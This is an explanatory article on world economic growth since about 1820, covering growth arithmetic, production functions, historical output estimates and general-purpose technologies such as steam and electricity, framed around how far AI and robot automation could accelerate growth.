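# World economic growth since industrialisation, and how far AI and robots could speed it up

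## Growth rates, doubling times and a hundredfold expansion

Economic growth is the rise over time in the value of the goods and services that people produce. It has been faster since the early nineteenth century than in any earlier period. The website HumanProgress puts world output at $1.2 trillion in 1820 and a little over $121 trillion in 2018, a hundredfold increase in just under two centuries. At about 3 per cent a year, the average since 1900, the next hundredfold increase would take about 150 years. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how long it would take if artificial intelligence (AI) and robots did most of the work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, and so expand a hundredfold in under seven years. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence,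 meaning AI that can do the work people do.) Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect growth to speed up only slowly, because the work that people still do would limit growth in the rest of the economy.

### What world output measures

The usual measure of a country's output is gross domestic product (GDP). *Gross Domestic Product*, Callen's explainer from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines it as the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but do not separately count the flour in it. GDP leaves out unpaid work at home and does not subtract the wear on machines and buildings.

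World output, or gross world product, is the total output of all countries. It also equals population multiplied by average income, as Tom Davidson pointed out in a 2021 post for the funder Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). Output per person rose by 1,271 per cent, or nearly fourteenfold, between 1820 and 2020, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). Population rose somewhat less than eightfold, and together the two increases raised world output about a hundredfold.

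Comparing output across two centuries and some 170 countries requires correcting for inflation and for differences in the cost of living. If every price doubled and nothing else changed, GDP in current money would double too, so statisticians divide by a price index to get "real" GDP. A haircut costs more in New York than in Bishkek, and market exchange rates miss most of that gap because haircuts aren't traded across borders. Statisticians therefore use purchasing power parity (PPP) rates, which give the amount of local currency that buys what one dollar buys in the United States. Output converted at these rates is measured in international dollars. Our World in Data's *What are international dollars?* (2025) puts US output per person in 2023 at 29 times India's at market exchange rates, but about eight times in international dollars.

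PPP rates affect measured world growth as well as the measured level of world output. The IMF computes global growth as an average of national growth rates, weighted by each country's share of world output at PPP, so a fast-growing poor country counts for more than it would at market exchange rates. The price surveys behind the weights are least reliable in poor countries, where surveyors often have to fill gaps with prices from large cities.

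Growth is harder to measure if machines make some things vastly cheaper while other prices stay the same, which is why Binder declines to convert physical output into GDP. Suppose an economy spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on personal care. Robots then multiply the quantity of manufactures by 100 and cut their price to a hundredth, while care stays as it was. Output has grown about fiftyfold at the old prices, but not quite doubled at the new ones. Statisticians often compromise by taking the geometric mean, which here gives a factor of ten. A forecast of "growth" therefore depends on whether the forecaster means tonnes of goods or value.

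### The arithmetic of compounding

The annual growth rate, g, is the percentage by which output rises in a year. At a steady rate, output after T years is the starting level multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting that factor equal to 100 and taking logarithms gives the time to a hundredfold:

T = ln 100 / ln(1 + g) ≈ 4.605 / ln(1 + g)

An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For low growth rates, 70 divided by the percentage rate is a good approximation. A hundredfold expansion takes about 6.64 doublings, whatever the growth rate.

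Some studies quote a continuous rate, r, under which output multiplies by e^r each year (e is about 2.718). It is related to the annual growth rate, g, by r = ln(1 + g), and output grows a hundredfold in 4.6/r years. The difference between the two rates is trivial at 3 per cent but large when growth is fast. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, for example, gives one estimate for an automated economy as a continuous rate of 0.788 a year, which multiplies output by 2.2 each year and doubles it in about ten and a half months. A reader who took 0.788 for an annual rate of 78.8 per cent would get a doubling time of more than 14 months.

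| Annual growth rate | Equivalent continuous rate | Doubling time (years) | Time to a hundredfold (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 35 | 233 |
| 3% | 3.0% | 23 | 156 |
| 5% | 4.9% | 14 | 94 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.3 | 48 |
| 15% | 14.0% | 5.0 | 33 |
| 30% | 26.2% | 2.6 | 17.6 |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 69.3% | 1.0 | 6.6 |

Each extra percentage point of growth saves less time as growth speeds up. Going from 2 to 3 per cent a year brings a hundredfold expansion forward by 77 years, while going from 30 to 31 per cent brings it forward by six months. Expanding a hundredfold in 20 years requires growth of about 26 per cent a year, and doing so in ten years requires about 58 per cent.

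Every row of the table assumes exponential growth, meaning a fixed percentage rate. Growth is accelerating, or "superexponential", when the rate itself rises. Take an economy that grows by 3 per cent in its first year, 4 per cent in its second, and one point more each year after that. It roughly doubles in ten years, which looks like a good boom next to the rise of a third in an economy that stays at 3 per cent. It is about ten times its original size after 20 years and passes the hundredfold mark in year 30, when it is growing by 32 per cent. Most of the expansion therefore comes in the last decade. The economy that stays at 3 per cent is 2.4 times its original size after 30 years.

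The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), define it as a year in which real gross world product exceeds 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes growth that only makes up for a slump. An economy that shrinks by a quarter and then regains its old size has grown by a third in the recovery. Vox noted in 2024 that neither Japan in the 1960s nor China in recent decades sustained growth of even 20 to 30 per cent.

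### Capital, labour and productivity

Why should it matter to the growth rate who, or what, does the work? Economists usually approach this through a production function:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Y is output. K is capital, the things people make in order to produce other things, such as machines, buildings, computers and robots. L is labour, and F describes how capital and labour combine. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers whatever makes the same machines and workers yield more, such as better technology or organisation. Economists usually assume that doubling both K and L doubles output, which they call constant returns to scale.

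Economists do not observe A directly, so they estimate its growth as a remainder, a method called growth accounting. They multiply the growth of each input by that input's share of income and subtract the total from the growth of output. *Backward Growth Accounting* (2025) applies this formula to a single firm. Suppose capital earns a third of income and labour two thirds. If output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, then capital accounts for one percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth, plus any errors in measuring the other terms.

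Adding capital alone runs into diminishing returns. Vox illustrates this with a coffee shop that has five baristas: the first espresso machine makes them far more productive, but the 200th adds nothing, because five people cannot run 200 machines. With a one-third share for capital and the simplest standard form of F (called Cobb–Douglas), doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26 per cent. Raising output a hundredfold this way would take a million times as much capital.

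How severe the problem is depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. This is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1 per cent. Writing it as ε, with a as the weight on capital, the standard formula (with A held at 1) is:

Y = [a·K^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−a)·L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

In the next table, capital and labour each start at one unit, a equals one third, and capital increases 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same.

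| Elasticity of substitution | Relation of capital to labour | Output after a hundredfold rise in capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Complements: scarce labour caps output | 1.5 times |
| 1 | Cobb–Douglas: the borderline case | 4.6 times |
| 2 | Substitutes: capital can drive growth by itself | 16 times |
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes: a machine replaces a worker outright | 34 times |

In the top row, adding more capital will never raise output above 1.5 times its starting level. In the bottom row, workers contribute only 2 per cent of output by the end, and each further doubling of capital almost doubles output. Because an economy makes its own capital, it can then keep growing without more people.

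Present-day economies fall in the upper half of the table. In their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret the evidence as showing an elasticity no higher than one, and Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. Those figures are for existing machines, and much of the dispute over future growth is about whether, and how much, AI and robots would raise the elasticity.

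### Some tasks, all cognitive tasks, all tasks

Economists studying automation often divide production into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or laying a pipe. Within a single task, a capable machine and a worker are perfect substitutes. Machines and workers doing different tasks are usually complements, since a finished building needs both the drawings and the pipes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution across tasks at 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), but note that published estimates range from below one to above one. If the elasticity is below one, total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit the total "weak links".

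Automating some tasks, even most of them, is fundamentally different from automating all of them. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, AI takes over a growing part of the cognitive work done by managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, but does not directly affect the jobs of electricians or construction workers. Output grows, but the work that still needs humans limits how far it can rise.

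Trammell and Korinek use "AGI" for AI that can perform every cognitive task at least as well as skilled people. Such a system would still need robots or human workers for physical tasks. Binder argues that capable robots would come quickly, because an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and robot bodies are not especially hard to build. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, physical tasks are also automated after cognitive ones, and AI directs human workers in the meantime. The gap could be much longer. In an illustrative calculation in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work only after about 92. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often find perception and movement harder than abstract reasoning. The calculation uses assumed costs, so it mostly shows how much the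 length of the gap depends on those costs.

Full automation means that machines can do every task needed for production at a competitive cost. Cost matters as much as ability, since a robot that does a plumber's job for ten times the plumber's wage would not replace the plumber. People could still work under full automation. Families may still prefer human babysitters, for example, but Binder argues that this would not slow the building of factories. Labour would no longer be the one input that an economy cannot manufacture. If machines also do the research, A may rise faster too, and growth could then accelerate.

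No economy has ever been fully automated, so the evidence on how fast one would grow is indirect. Historical statistics and economic history show how quickly output rose, and why, while people did the work. Estimates going back thousands of years are relevant to whether the growth rate can keep rising. Researchers use growth models to work out what follows from assumptions about substitution and research, and growth accounting to connect some of those assumptions to past data. They have also used input-output tables, official records of what every industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast automated industry could reproduce itself. Other evidence includes measurements of what AI has added to output so far, and scenarios and surveys in which economists and AI researchers have put numbers on their expectations.

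## World output since 1870

World output in 2025 was roughly 65 times its 1870 level and a little over 100 times its 1820 level. Nobody measured world output in 1820 or 1870, so economists estimated the nineteenth-century figures much later, country by country. The British economist Angus Maddison began the best-known series, which researchers at the University of Groningen continue as the Maddison Project.

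### How economists reconstruct past output

Maddison needed three things for each country: its population, an index of the volume of its output at its own constant prices, and a purchasing power rate to convert that output into a common currency in one benchmark year, 1990. The OECD's *The World Economy*, the volume that carries his estimates, counts population series for 221 countries and output series for 179, with conversion rates covering 99.3 per cent of world output. The other 42 countries needed proxies. From the benchmark year, Maddison worked backwards:

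Y_t = Y_1990 × (V_t / V_1990)

Y is output in 1990 international dollars and V is the volume index. If a country produced $50 billion in 1990, and its volume index was five times as high in 1990 as in 1913, its 1913 output enters the world total as $10 billion.

Good volume indices are scarce before 1950. Only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, judged none of them suitable. He relied on accounts that statistical offices and economic historians compiled later and linked to the official post-war series. Norway's accounts go back to 1865. For Bulgaria, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia between 1870 and the 1920s, he used other researchers' proxy estimates. He gave no annual figures for Africa before 1950.

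Newer databases combine several sources. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards. For earlier years it works back from the World Bank's 1990 level, using growth rates from the Maddison Project back to 1820 and from Maddison's own final database before that. This preserves the growth rates in each source but not the levels, so dollar figures from different series are not comparable. Maddison's figure for 1820, for instance, is $0.7 trillion in 1990 dollars, while HumanProgress's is $1.2 trillion in 2011 dollars.

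### Growth from 1820 to 2025

The table uses Maddison's benchmark years. The growth rates are annual averages since the previous row, in per cent.

| Year | Population (billions) | Output (trillions of 1990 international dollars) | Output per person (dollars) | Growth of output | Growth of population | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 667 | – | – | – |
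| 1870 | 1.27 | 1.11 | 875 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1913 | 1.79 | 2.73 | 1,525 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1950 | 2.52 | 5.33 | 2,111 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1973 | 3.92 | 16.0 | 4,091 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 2001 | 6.15 | 37.2 | 6,049 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2025 (extended) | 8.2 | 72 | 8,800 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Maddison's figures end in 2001. The last row extends them to 2025 at 2.8 per cent a year, the average growth rate that HumanProgress gives for the years after 2000, with an assumed population of 8.2 billion. At 3 per cent a year, output in 2025 would be about $76 trillion instead of $72 trillion.

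World growth more than doubled after 1870, from 0.9 to 2.1 per cent a year. Part of the rise came from fast-growing countries becoming a larger part of the total, which raises world growth even if no country speeds up. China and India together produced 49 per cent of world output in 1820. Over the next 50 years China's output shrank while US output grew by 4.2 per cent a year, and by 1913 the share of China and India had fallen to 16 per cent.

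Growth then slowed between 1913 and 1950, a period that included two world wars and the Great Depression. Western Europe grew by only 1.2 per cent a year, against 2.8 per cent in the United States. Growth was the fastest on record from 1950 to 1973, when every region grew by at least 4 per cent a year, and Japan by 9.3 per cent. Even at the world's 1950–73 pace, output would take 96 years to grow a hundredfold.

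Since 1973 growth has stayed close to 3 per cent a year, with output per person growing a little faster as population growth has slowed. The IMF put world growth at 3.5 per cent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 per cent for 2026 and 3.4 per cent for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The 2026 slowdown is due to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which a quarter of the world's seaborne oil used to pass. The IMF estimated that the closure took about 0.3 percentage points off growth that year after other suppliers had made up part of the loss, as Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reported.

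Since 1870, population has risen 6.4-fold and output per person about tenfold, so total output has risen about 65-fold. Output had already grown by 60 per cent between 1820 and 1870, so it is now about 104 times its 1820 level. According to HumanProgress, output rose 36-fold between 1900 and 2018. The claim that output has grown a hundredfold since industrialisation is therefore right only if industrialisation is dated from around 1820. If growth continues at 3 per cent a year, world output will reach a hundred times its 1870 level in about 2040.

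### The frontier and the countries that caught up

The United States has been among the richest countries for most of this period, so its growth is a fair guide to how fast an economy can grow when it has few richer countries to learn from. In Maddison's figures, US output per person rose from about $2,400 in 1870 to $27,900 in 2001, an average of 1.9 per cent a year. The average stayed between 1.6 and 2.5 per cent in each of the four periods between his benchmark years. Railways, electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time, but none of them changed the growth rate much for long. *On the measurement of growth over the long run* (Guthmann, 2025) estimates growth of 1.6 per cent a year for 1870 to 2020, using a method that corrects for changes in how statisticians have calculated GDP.

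Poorer countries have grown much faster while adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Japan's output per person was a fifth of the American level in 1950 and more than two thirds of it in 1973. It grew 8.1 per cent a year over those 23 years, the fastest sustained rate among the large economies in Maddison's tables, then slowed to 2.1 per cent a year between 1973 and 2001. South Korea grew roughly 7 per cent a year for about three decades from the early 1960s.

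Estimates of China's growth differ widely. Output per person grew by 5.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 2001 in Maddison's figures, and by 5.8 per cent a year from 1990 to 2010 in Guthmann's, the fastest two decades for China in his series. Official statistics show faster growth, with total output rising by an average of 7.6 per cent a year between 1960 and 2019, against 5.6 per cent in Guthmann's estimates. Over 59 years, the official rate would multiply output by more than 70, and Guthmann's by 25.

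Japan's total output rose nearly eightfold between 1950 and 1973, or 9.3 per cent a year. At that rate, a hundredfold expansion would take 52 years. Explosive growth, at 30 per cent a year, would be more than three times as fast as the quickest catch-up growth. The comparison is a limited guide to an automated economy, because people still did most of the work in all these countries.

### How far the figures can be trusted

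The first difficulty is the choice of benchmark year. Relative prices change over time, so purchasing power rates for 1990 and 2011 imply different relative incomes, and projecting them back a century gives different pictures of the past. The choice also changes measured world growth. For example, if two countries each produce $100 billion in the benchmark year, and one has doubled its output since 1870 while the other has increased its output tenfold, their combined output has risen from $60 billion to $200 billion, or 3.3 times. If a new benchmark doubles the second country's measured output in every year, leaving both countries' growth rates unchanged, the combined total has risen from $70 billion to $300 billion, or 4.3 times.

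Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, compared estimates of income before 1940 based on the 1990 benchmark, the 2011 benchmark, and several benchmarks at once. They kept 1990 as the anchor but added a separate comparison of Britain and the United States for about 1909. They also built the 2011 benchmark into the figures after 1990, adding a constant correction to each country's annual growth rate between 1990 and 2011 so that the series matches both benchmarks. The database therefore no longer reproduces official growth rates exactly for those years.

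The corrections can be large. *GDP per capita* (Roser, Ortiz-Ospina and Lippolis, 2025) reprints the Maddison Project's notes on its data, which describe a correction for China. Working back from the 2011 benchmark with official growth rates put Chinese incomes between 1890 and the early 1950s well below what people needed to survive, so the estimates could not be right. The Project instead adopted the economist Harry Wu's lower growth estimates for the years since 1950, which raised the earlier incomes to a plausible level. The British and American figures also changed. Maddison had estimated that the United States overtook Britain early in the twentieth century. A price comparison for 1907–09 put US output per person 26 per cent above Britain's, and with that correction the two countries were already level in 1880.

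Statisticians also calculate growth in different ways. Guthmann illustrates this with an imaginary economy that makes only food and manufactured goods, with productivity rising by 1 per cent a period in food and 5 per cent in manufacturing. He applies five methods that statisticians use, or could use, to the same 30 periods. The measured growth rate ranges from 3.9 to 4.9 per cent, so output triples by the lowest measure and quadruples by the highest. The highest figure comes from valuing everything at first-period prices.

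Missing data can also make growth appear to accelerate. In Guthmann's example, the statistical office records only half of all manufacturing sales for the first 15 periods and 90 per cent after that. Measured growth is almost 30 per cent too low in the early periods but only 4 per cent too low in the later ones. Real records have improved in much the same way. The official US accounts show growth of 3.6 per cent a year from 1929 to 1957, while the economist John Kendrick, using the methods of historical reconstruction, estimated just under 3 per cent.

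Guthmann scales recent official growth down to make it comparable with the historical estimates. He finds that world output per person rose by 1.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 2019, compared with 2.2 per cent in the Maddison Project's 2020 release. In his series, output per person was 10.5 times as high in 2020 as in 1820, rather than nearly 14 times. He still finds that growth was faster after 1950 than in the 130 years before. Scaling recent growth down is a debatable correction. If modern methods capture improvements in quality that the older ones missed, it would make more sense to raise the historical growth rates.

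New goods suggest a larger correction in the same direction. A price index can follow the cost of bread over two centuries, but it has no 1820 price for antibiotics or air travel. William Nordhaus argued that standard output series badly understate growth for this reason. Building on his argument, DeLong (1998) estimated that about three quarters of world spending goes on types of goods that did not exist in 1800, and so multiplied the growth of output per person since then by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. This raised his estimate of world output growth in the twentieth century from 3.0 to 3.7 per cent a year. A forecast for an automated economy can be compared with past growth only if both treat new goods the same way.

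The next table shows how these choices change the multiple. Guthmann's figures are per person, so the table combines them with world population, taken as 7.8 billion in 2020.

| Series | End year | Multiple since 1820 | Multiple since 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanProgress | 2018 | 101 | – |
| Maddison | 2001 | 53 | 33 |
| Maddison, extended at 2.8 per cent a year | 2025 | 104 | 65 |
| Guthmann | 2020 | 79 | 48 |
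| DeLong, without new goods | 2000 | 59 (since 1800) | 30 (since 1875) |
| DeLong, with new goods | 2000 | 234 (since 1800) | 72 (since 1875) |

The nineteenth-century figures in any such series are the least reliable. The Maddison Project warns in its notes that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900, or before 1950 in sub-Saharan Africa. Independent estimates for the same country can differ widely. Maddison put Dutch output per person in 1820 at $1,838, while the economic historian Leandro Prados, working from the usual relationship between exchange rates and purchasing power, arrived at the equivalent of $1,006. Dutch growth from 1820 to 1900 is 0.8 per cent a year on Maddison's estimates and 1.3 per cent on Prados's. Maddison thought Prados's method too unreliable to justify changing his own figures, partly because it assumes that a relationship observed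 between 1950 and 1990 also held in 1820.

Errors of this size affect the long-run growth rate much less than the level of output. If world output in 1870 was really twice Maddison's estimate, average growth from 1870 to 2025 was about 2.3 per cent a year instead of 2.7. No plausible revision would raise the growth rate from 3 per cent to 10. Errors matter more over short periods. An error of 20 per cent in the 1820 figure alone would shift measured annual growth between 1820 and 1870 by almost 0.4 percentage points, when the estimate is only 0.9 per cent. The size and timing of the early acceleration are therefore much less certain than the pace of growth since 1950.

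## Why industrial growth kept compounding

A single invention raises output only until it has been widely adopted. Replacing a waterwheel with a steam engine lets a mill run more looms, but once every mill has an engine, growth from that source stops. Output per person has nevertheless kept rising for two centuries. Economic historians say this is mainly because industrial societies began regularly investing part of each gain in more machines and paying people to find the next improvement.

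### From one gain to the next

The loop began when machines and fossil fuel took over work that muscle, wind and water had done. Britain had about 5,000 horsepower of steam engines in 1760 and 9.7 million in 1907, according to figures reproduced in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004). Water and wind power together peaked at about 240,000 horsepower.

Owners then put part of the extra output into more machines. Crafts's figures imply that Britain's capital stock grew by about 0.6 per cent a year between 1760 and 1780 and by more than 2 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873. Railways took much of this investment. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the railways' capital equalled 30 per cent of British GDP. Reinvestment compounds because a country that saves a fixed share of its income has more to invest each time its income rises.

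Engineers also kept improving their machines. The engines in use before James Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine, patented in 1769, needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. One improvement often made another worthwhile. Early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo, and in 1870 steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were unprofitable. With better engines and the cheap steel of the 1880s, steamships could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East by the 1890s.

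Without this last step the loop would have run down, because extra engines of the same kind run into diminishing returns.

### DeLong's case for 1870

Inventors improved machines long before anyone organised the work. In *Slouching Tweetstorm*, a commentary on the book *Slouching Towards Utopia*, DeLong argues that the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation and a globalised economy, which all emerged around 1870, together made invention routine. Laboratories employed people to develop new technology, corporations put it to use on a large scale, and steamships, railways and telegraph cables carried it around the world.

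DeLong measures the change with an index of the value of useful ideas in use around the world. By his estimate it grew by about 0.45 per cent a year in the century before 1870 and by 2.1 per cent a year from 1870 to 2010. The index multiplies average income by the square root of population:

H = y × √N, so that growth of H ≈ growth of y + ½ × growth of N

H is the index, y is real income per person and N is world population. Population is in the formula because land and other resources are limited. If twice as many people earn the same average income from the same land, they must have learned to use it better. The square root is a compromise between ignoring population and giving it full weight. Between 1870 and 2010 income per person rose about 8.8-fold and population sixfold, so the index would have risen 8.8-fold under the first approach and 53-fold under the second. DeLong's version rose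 21.5-fold, which is closer to 2.2 per cent a year than to 2.1. He calls the estimate a "very crude personal guess".

DeLong thinks growth could have petered out. Under his formula, if ideas had gone on improving at 0.45 per cent a year, population growth of 0.9 per cent would have cancelled the gain and left average income flat. The first Industrial Revolution had also depended on very cheap coal, which in his view was running out by 1870. Without the three institutions, he suggests, the world today might have 5 billion people and roughly the technology of 1895.

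Critics doubt both the date and the causes. The blog Strange Loop Canon sees "no magic in 1870", only the results of long trends. Investors had pooled their capital in the Dutch East India Company in 1602, and German universities had research laboratories in the nineteenth century before industry did. Bessemer's cheap steel process dates from the 1850s and did not come from an industrial laboratory. The Overshoot's review, *"Slouching Towards Utopia" and "The Long 20th Century"*, accepts 1870 as the break but complains that the book hardly discusses laboratories or corporations, and so never explains how the new engine of growth worked.

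Applying DeLong's formula to Maddison's world figures gives a rough check on the date. The index grows by 0.7 per cent a year between 1820 and 1870 and by 1.7 per cent between 1870 and 1913. DeLong gives the same 1.7 per cent for the later period in *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress*, a 2022 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. The index's growth slows to 1.4 per cent between 1913 and 1950, jumps to 3.9 per cent between 1950 and 1973 and then falls back to 2.2 per cent. Growth rose clearly after 1870, but it rose more after 1950.

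National figures fit the 1870 date less well. In Crafts's growth accounts for Britain, TFP grew by 0.75 per cent a year in both 1831–73 and 1873–99. Estimates in David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, suggest that the change in the United States came nearer 1890. Some of the worldwide acceleration after 1870 may reflect more countries industrialising.

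The index also cannot separate ideas from investment. If firms had only bought more of the same machines, income would have risen, and the index would have counted the rise as new knowledge. Growth accounting and studies of single technologies both try to separate the two.

### How long steam and electricity took

Economists call steam and electricity general-purpose technologies, meaning that they have many uses and can be improved a great deal. Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. He counted two effects: the growth of steam capital per worker, multiplied by that capital's share of national income, and the savings from cheaper steam power.

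His calculation for stationary engines between 1870 and 1910 shows how the second part works. After correcting for inflation, a horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives about £38 million, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that adds 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

The table gives his totals for each use of steam, in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker. A dash means the use did not yet exist or was too small to count.

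| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed very little to growth during the period that textbooks call the Industrial Revolution. Crafts's accounts imply that British output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, and that steam supplied about a twentieth of that growth. Its contribution peaked about 80 years after Watt's engine, when steam accounted for perhaps a third of productivity growth. Early engines burned too much coal to compete with water in most places, and steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam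 power.

Crafts leaves out indirect benefits, such as factories that could grow larger or move closer together because they had better engines. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 and possibly important afterwards, which would strengthen his conclusion about timing. But his estimates may overstate what Britain would have lost without steam. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that, without steam, investors would have earned a normal return on something else, so only the cost savings should count. On that view, steam's peak contribution falls by about half, to 0.21 points.

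American factories were quicker to benefit from electricity, but they still took decades. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in US factories in 1899 (David 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*), and their share took about two more decades to reach half. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, it was about 78 per cent (Devine 1983).

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why factory owners waited to make full use of electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Many owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of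 the work, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. But this usually required a new factory, and it did not pay to scrap an old one that still worked.

Productivity rose sharply once firms did rebuild. TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year, and it sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Over the decade TFP rose by 76 per cent in manufacturing, 14 per cent in farming and 22 per cent, or 2 per cent a year, in the private economy as a whole. The surge in manufacturing raised total growth much less because most people worked in other sectors.

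Electricity may not explain most of the productivity growth of the 1920s. David and Wright themselves attribute part of it to the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed, industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices, and employers hired more selectively. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2015) estimates that electrical capital accounted for only 28 per cent of TFP growth in manufacturing in the 1920s, even including its indirect benefits. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou) compares the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and finds no general productivity bonus.

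These studies make it unlikely that any single machine drove growth for long. Many improvements overlapped, each spreading slowly, and their combined effect grew much more steadily than the effect of any one of them. The slow spread is also a reason for caution about AI. However, the delays came largely from the time people took to redesign engines and replace factories, so a technology that helped with the redesign might spread faster.

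### Solow's accounting for the United States

In 1957 the American economist Robert Solow tried to separate the two parts of the loop: how much of the rise in productivity came from having more machines, and how much from everything else. He used US data for 1909 to 1949 and the growth-accounting method, applied to output per hour of work:

ΔA/A = Δy/y − s × Δk/k

Here y is output per hour, k is capital per hour and s is capital's share of national income. ΔA/A is TFP growth, which Solow called technical change.

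Output per hour roughly doubled over the 40 years. Solow attributed about one eighth of the increase to extra capital and seven eighths to technical change. The economist John Kendrick soon reached a similar result for 1869 to 1953, attributing 80 per cent of labour productivity growth to TFP.

Later researchers counted more of the improvement in workers' education and skills, which reduced the share of growth that Solow and Kendrick had left unexplained. Bakker and colleagues estimate that the quality of American labour rose by about 0.8 per cent a year between 1899 and 1941, against about 0.3 per cent in Kendrick's figures. Their estimate of TFP growth is therefore lower, at 1.3 per cent a year instead of 1.7. Even at this lower rate, TFP is still the main source of growth in output per hour.

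The split was different in other periods. David reports that between the 1830s and the 1880s, most of the growth in American labour productivity came from more capital per worker, and TFP grew slowly. TFP then grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. So machines alone could raise productivity for decades while a country was still building its railways and factories. In the twentieth century, continued growth came to depend mostly on something other than adding machines.

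"Technical change" is a loose label here, since it also covers the movement of workers out of farming and, like any TFP figure, errors in the data. The method also treats investment as separate from invention, although firms often invest because an invention has made it profitable. A factory built in 1925 to use electric motors counts partly as capital, even if its owner would never have built it without the motors. Solow's one eighth is therefore the share of growth that the accounts assign to capital, not an estimate of how much growth would have been lost without investment. That loss could be far larger, since most new techniques had to be built into new equipment.

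### The input that could not be multiplied

Extra machines added little by themselves, as Britain's power supply roughly illustrates. Between 1830 and 1907 the total horsepower of its engines, waterwheels and windmills rose 28-fold. Over about the same period, Crafts's growth accounts imply, labour input rose about 2.3-fold and GDP about fivefold. Each worker therefore had about 12 times as much power but produced a little over twice as much, though power is only one kind of capital.

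A factory can make a steam engine in weeks, but a worker takes some 15 or 20 years to raise and train, and parents do not have more children when employers need more workers. Employers could recruit from farms or from abroad, as American industry did before 1914, but this only moved workers from elsewhere. Capital therefore grew faster than labour, leaving fewer people to run each additional machine.

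To see how this affects growth, imagine an economy whose capital is worth three years of output. It invests 24 per cent of output each year, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. Investment adds 8 per cent to the capital stock and wear removes 5 per cent, so capital grows by 3 per cent. If the workforce and technology don't change and capital earns a third of income, output grows by only about 1 per cent. By the time capital has doubled, output is up by 26 per cent, and replacing worn-out machines takes nearly all of the 24 per cent of output that is invested, so growth almost stops.

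If the workforce now grows by 1 per cent a year and TFP by 1.3 per cent, output grows by 3 per cent, as in the earlier growth-accounting example. Because output grows as fast as capital, the same rate of investment can support 3 per cent growth indefinitely. A higher savings rate would speed up growth for a while, but it would not change the long-run rate, which depends on how fast the workforce and technology grow. Until now, technology has depended on people too, because scientists and engineers did the research.

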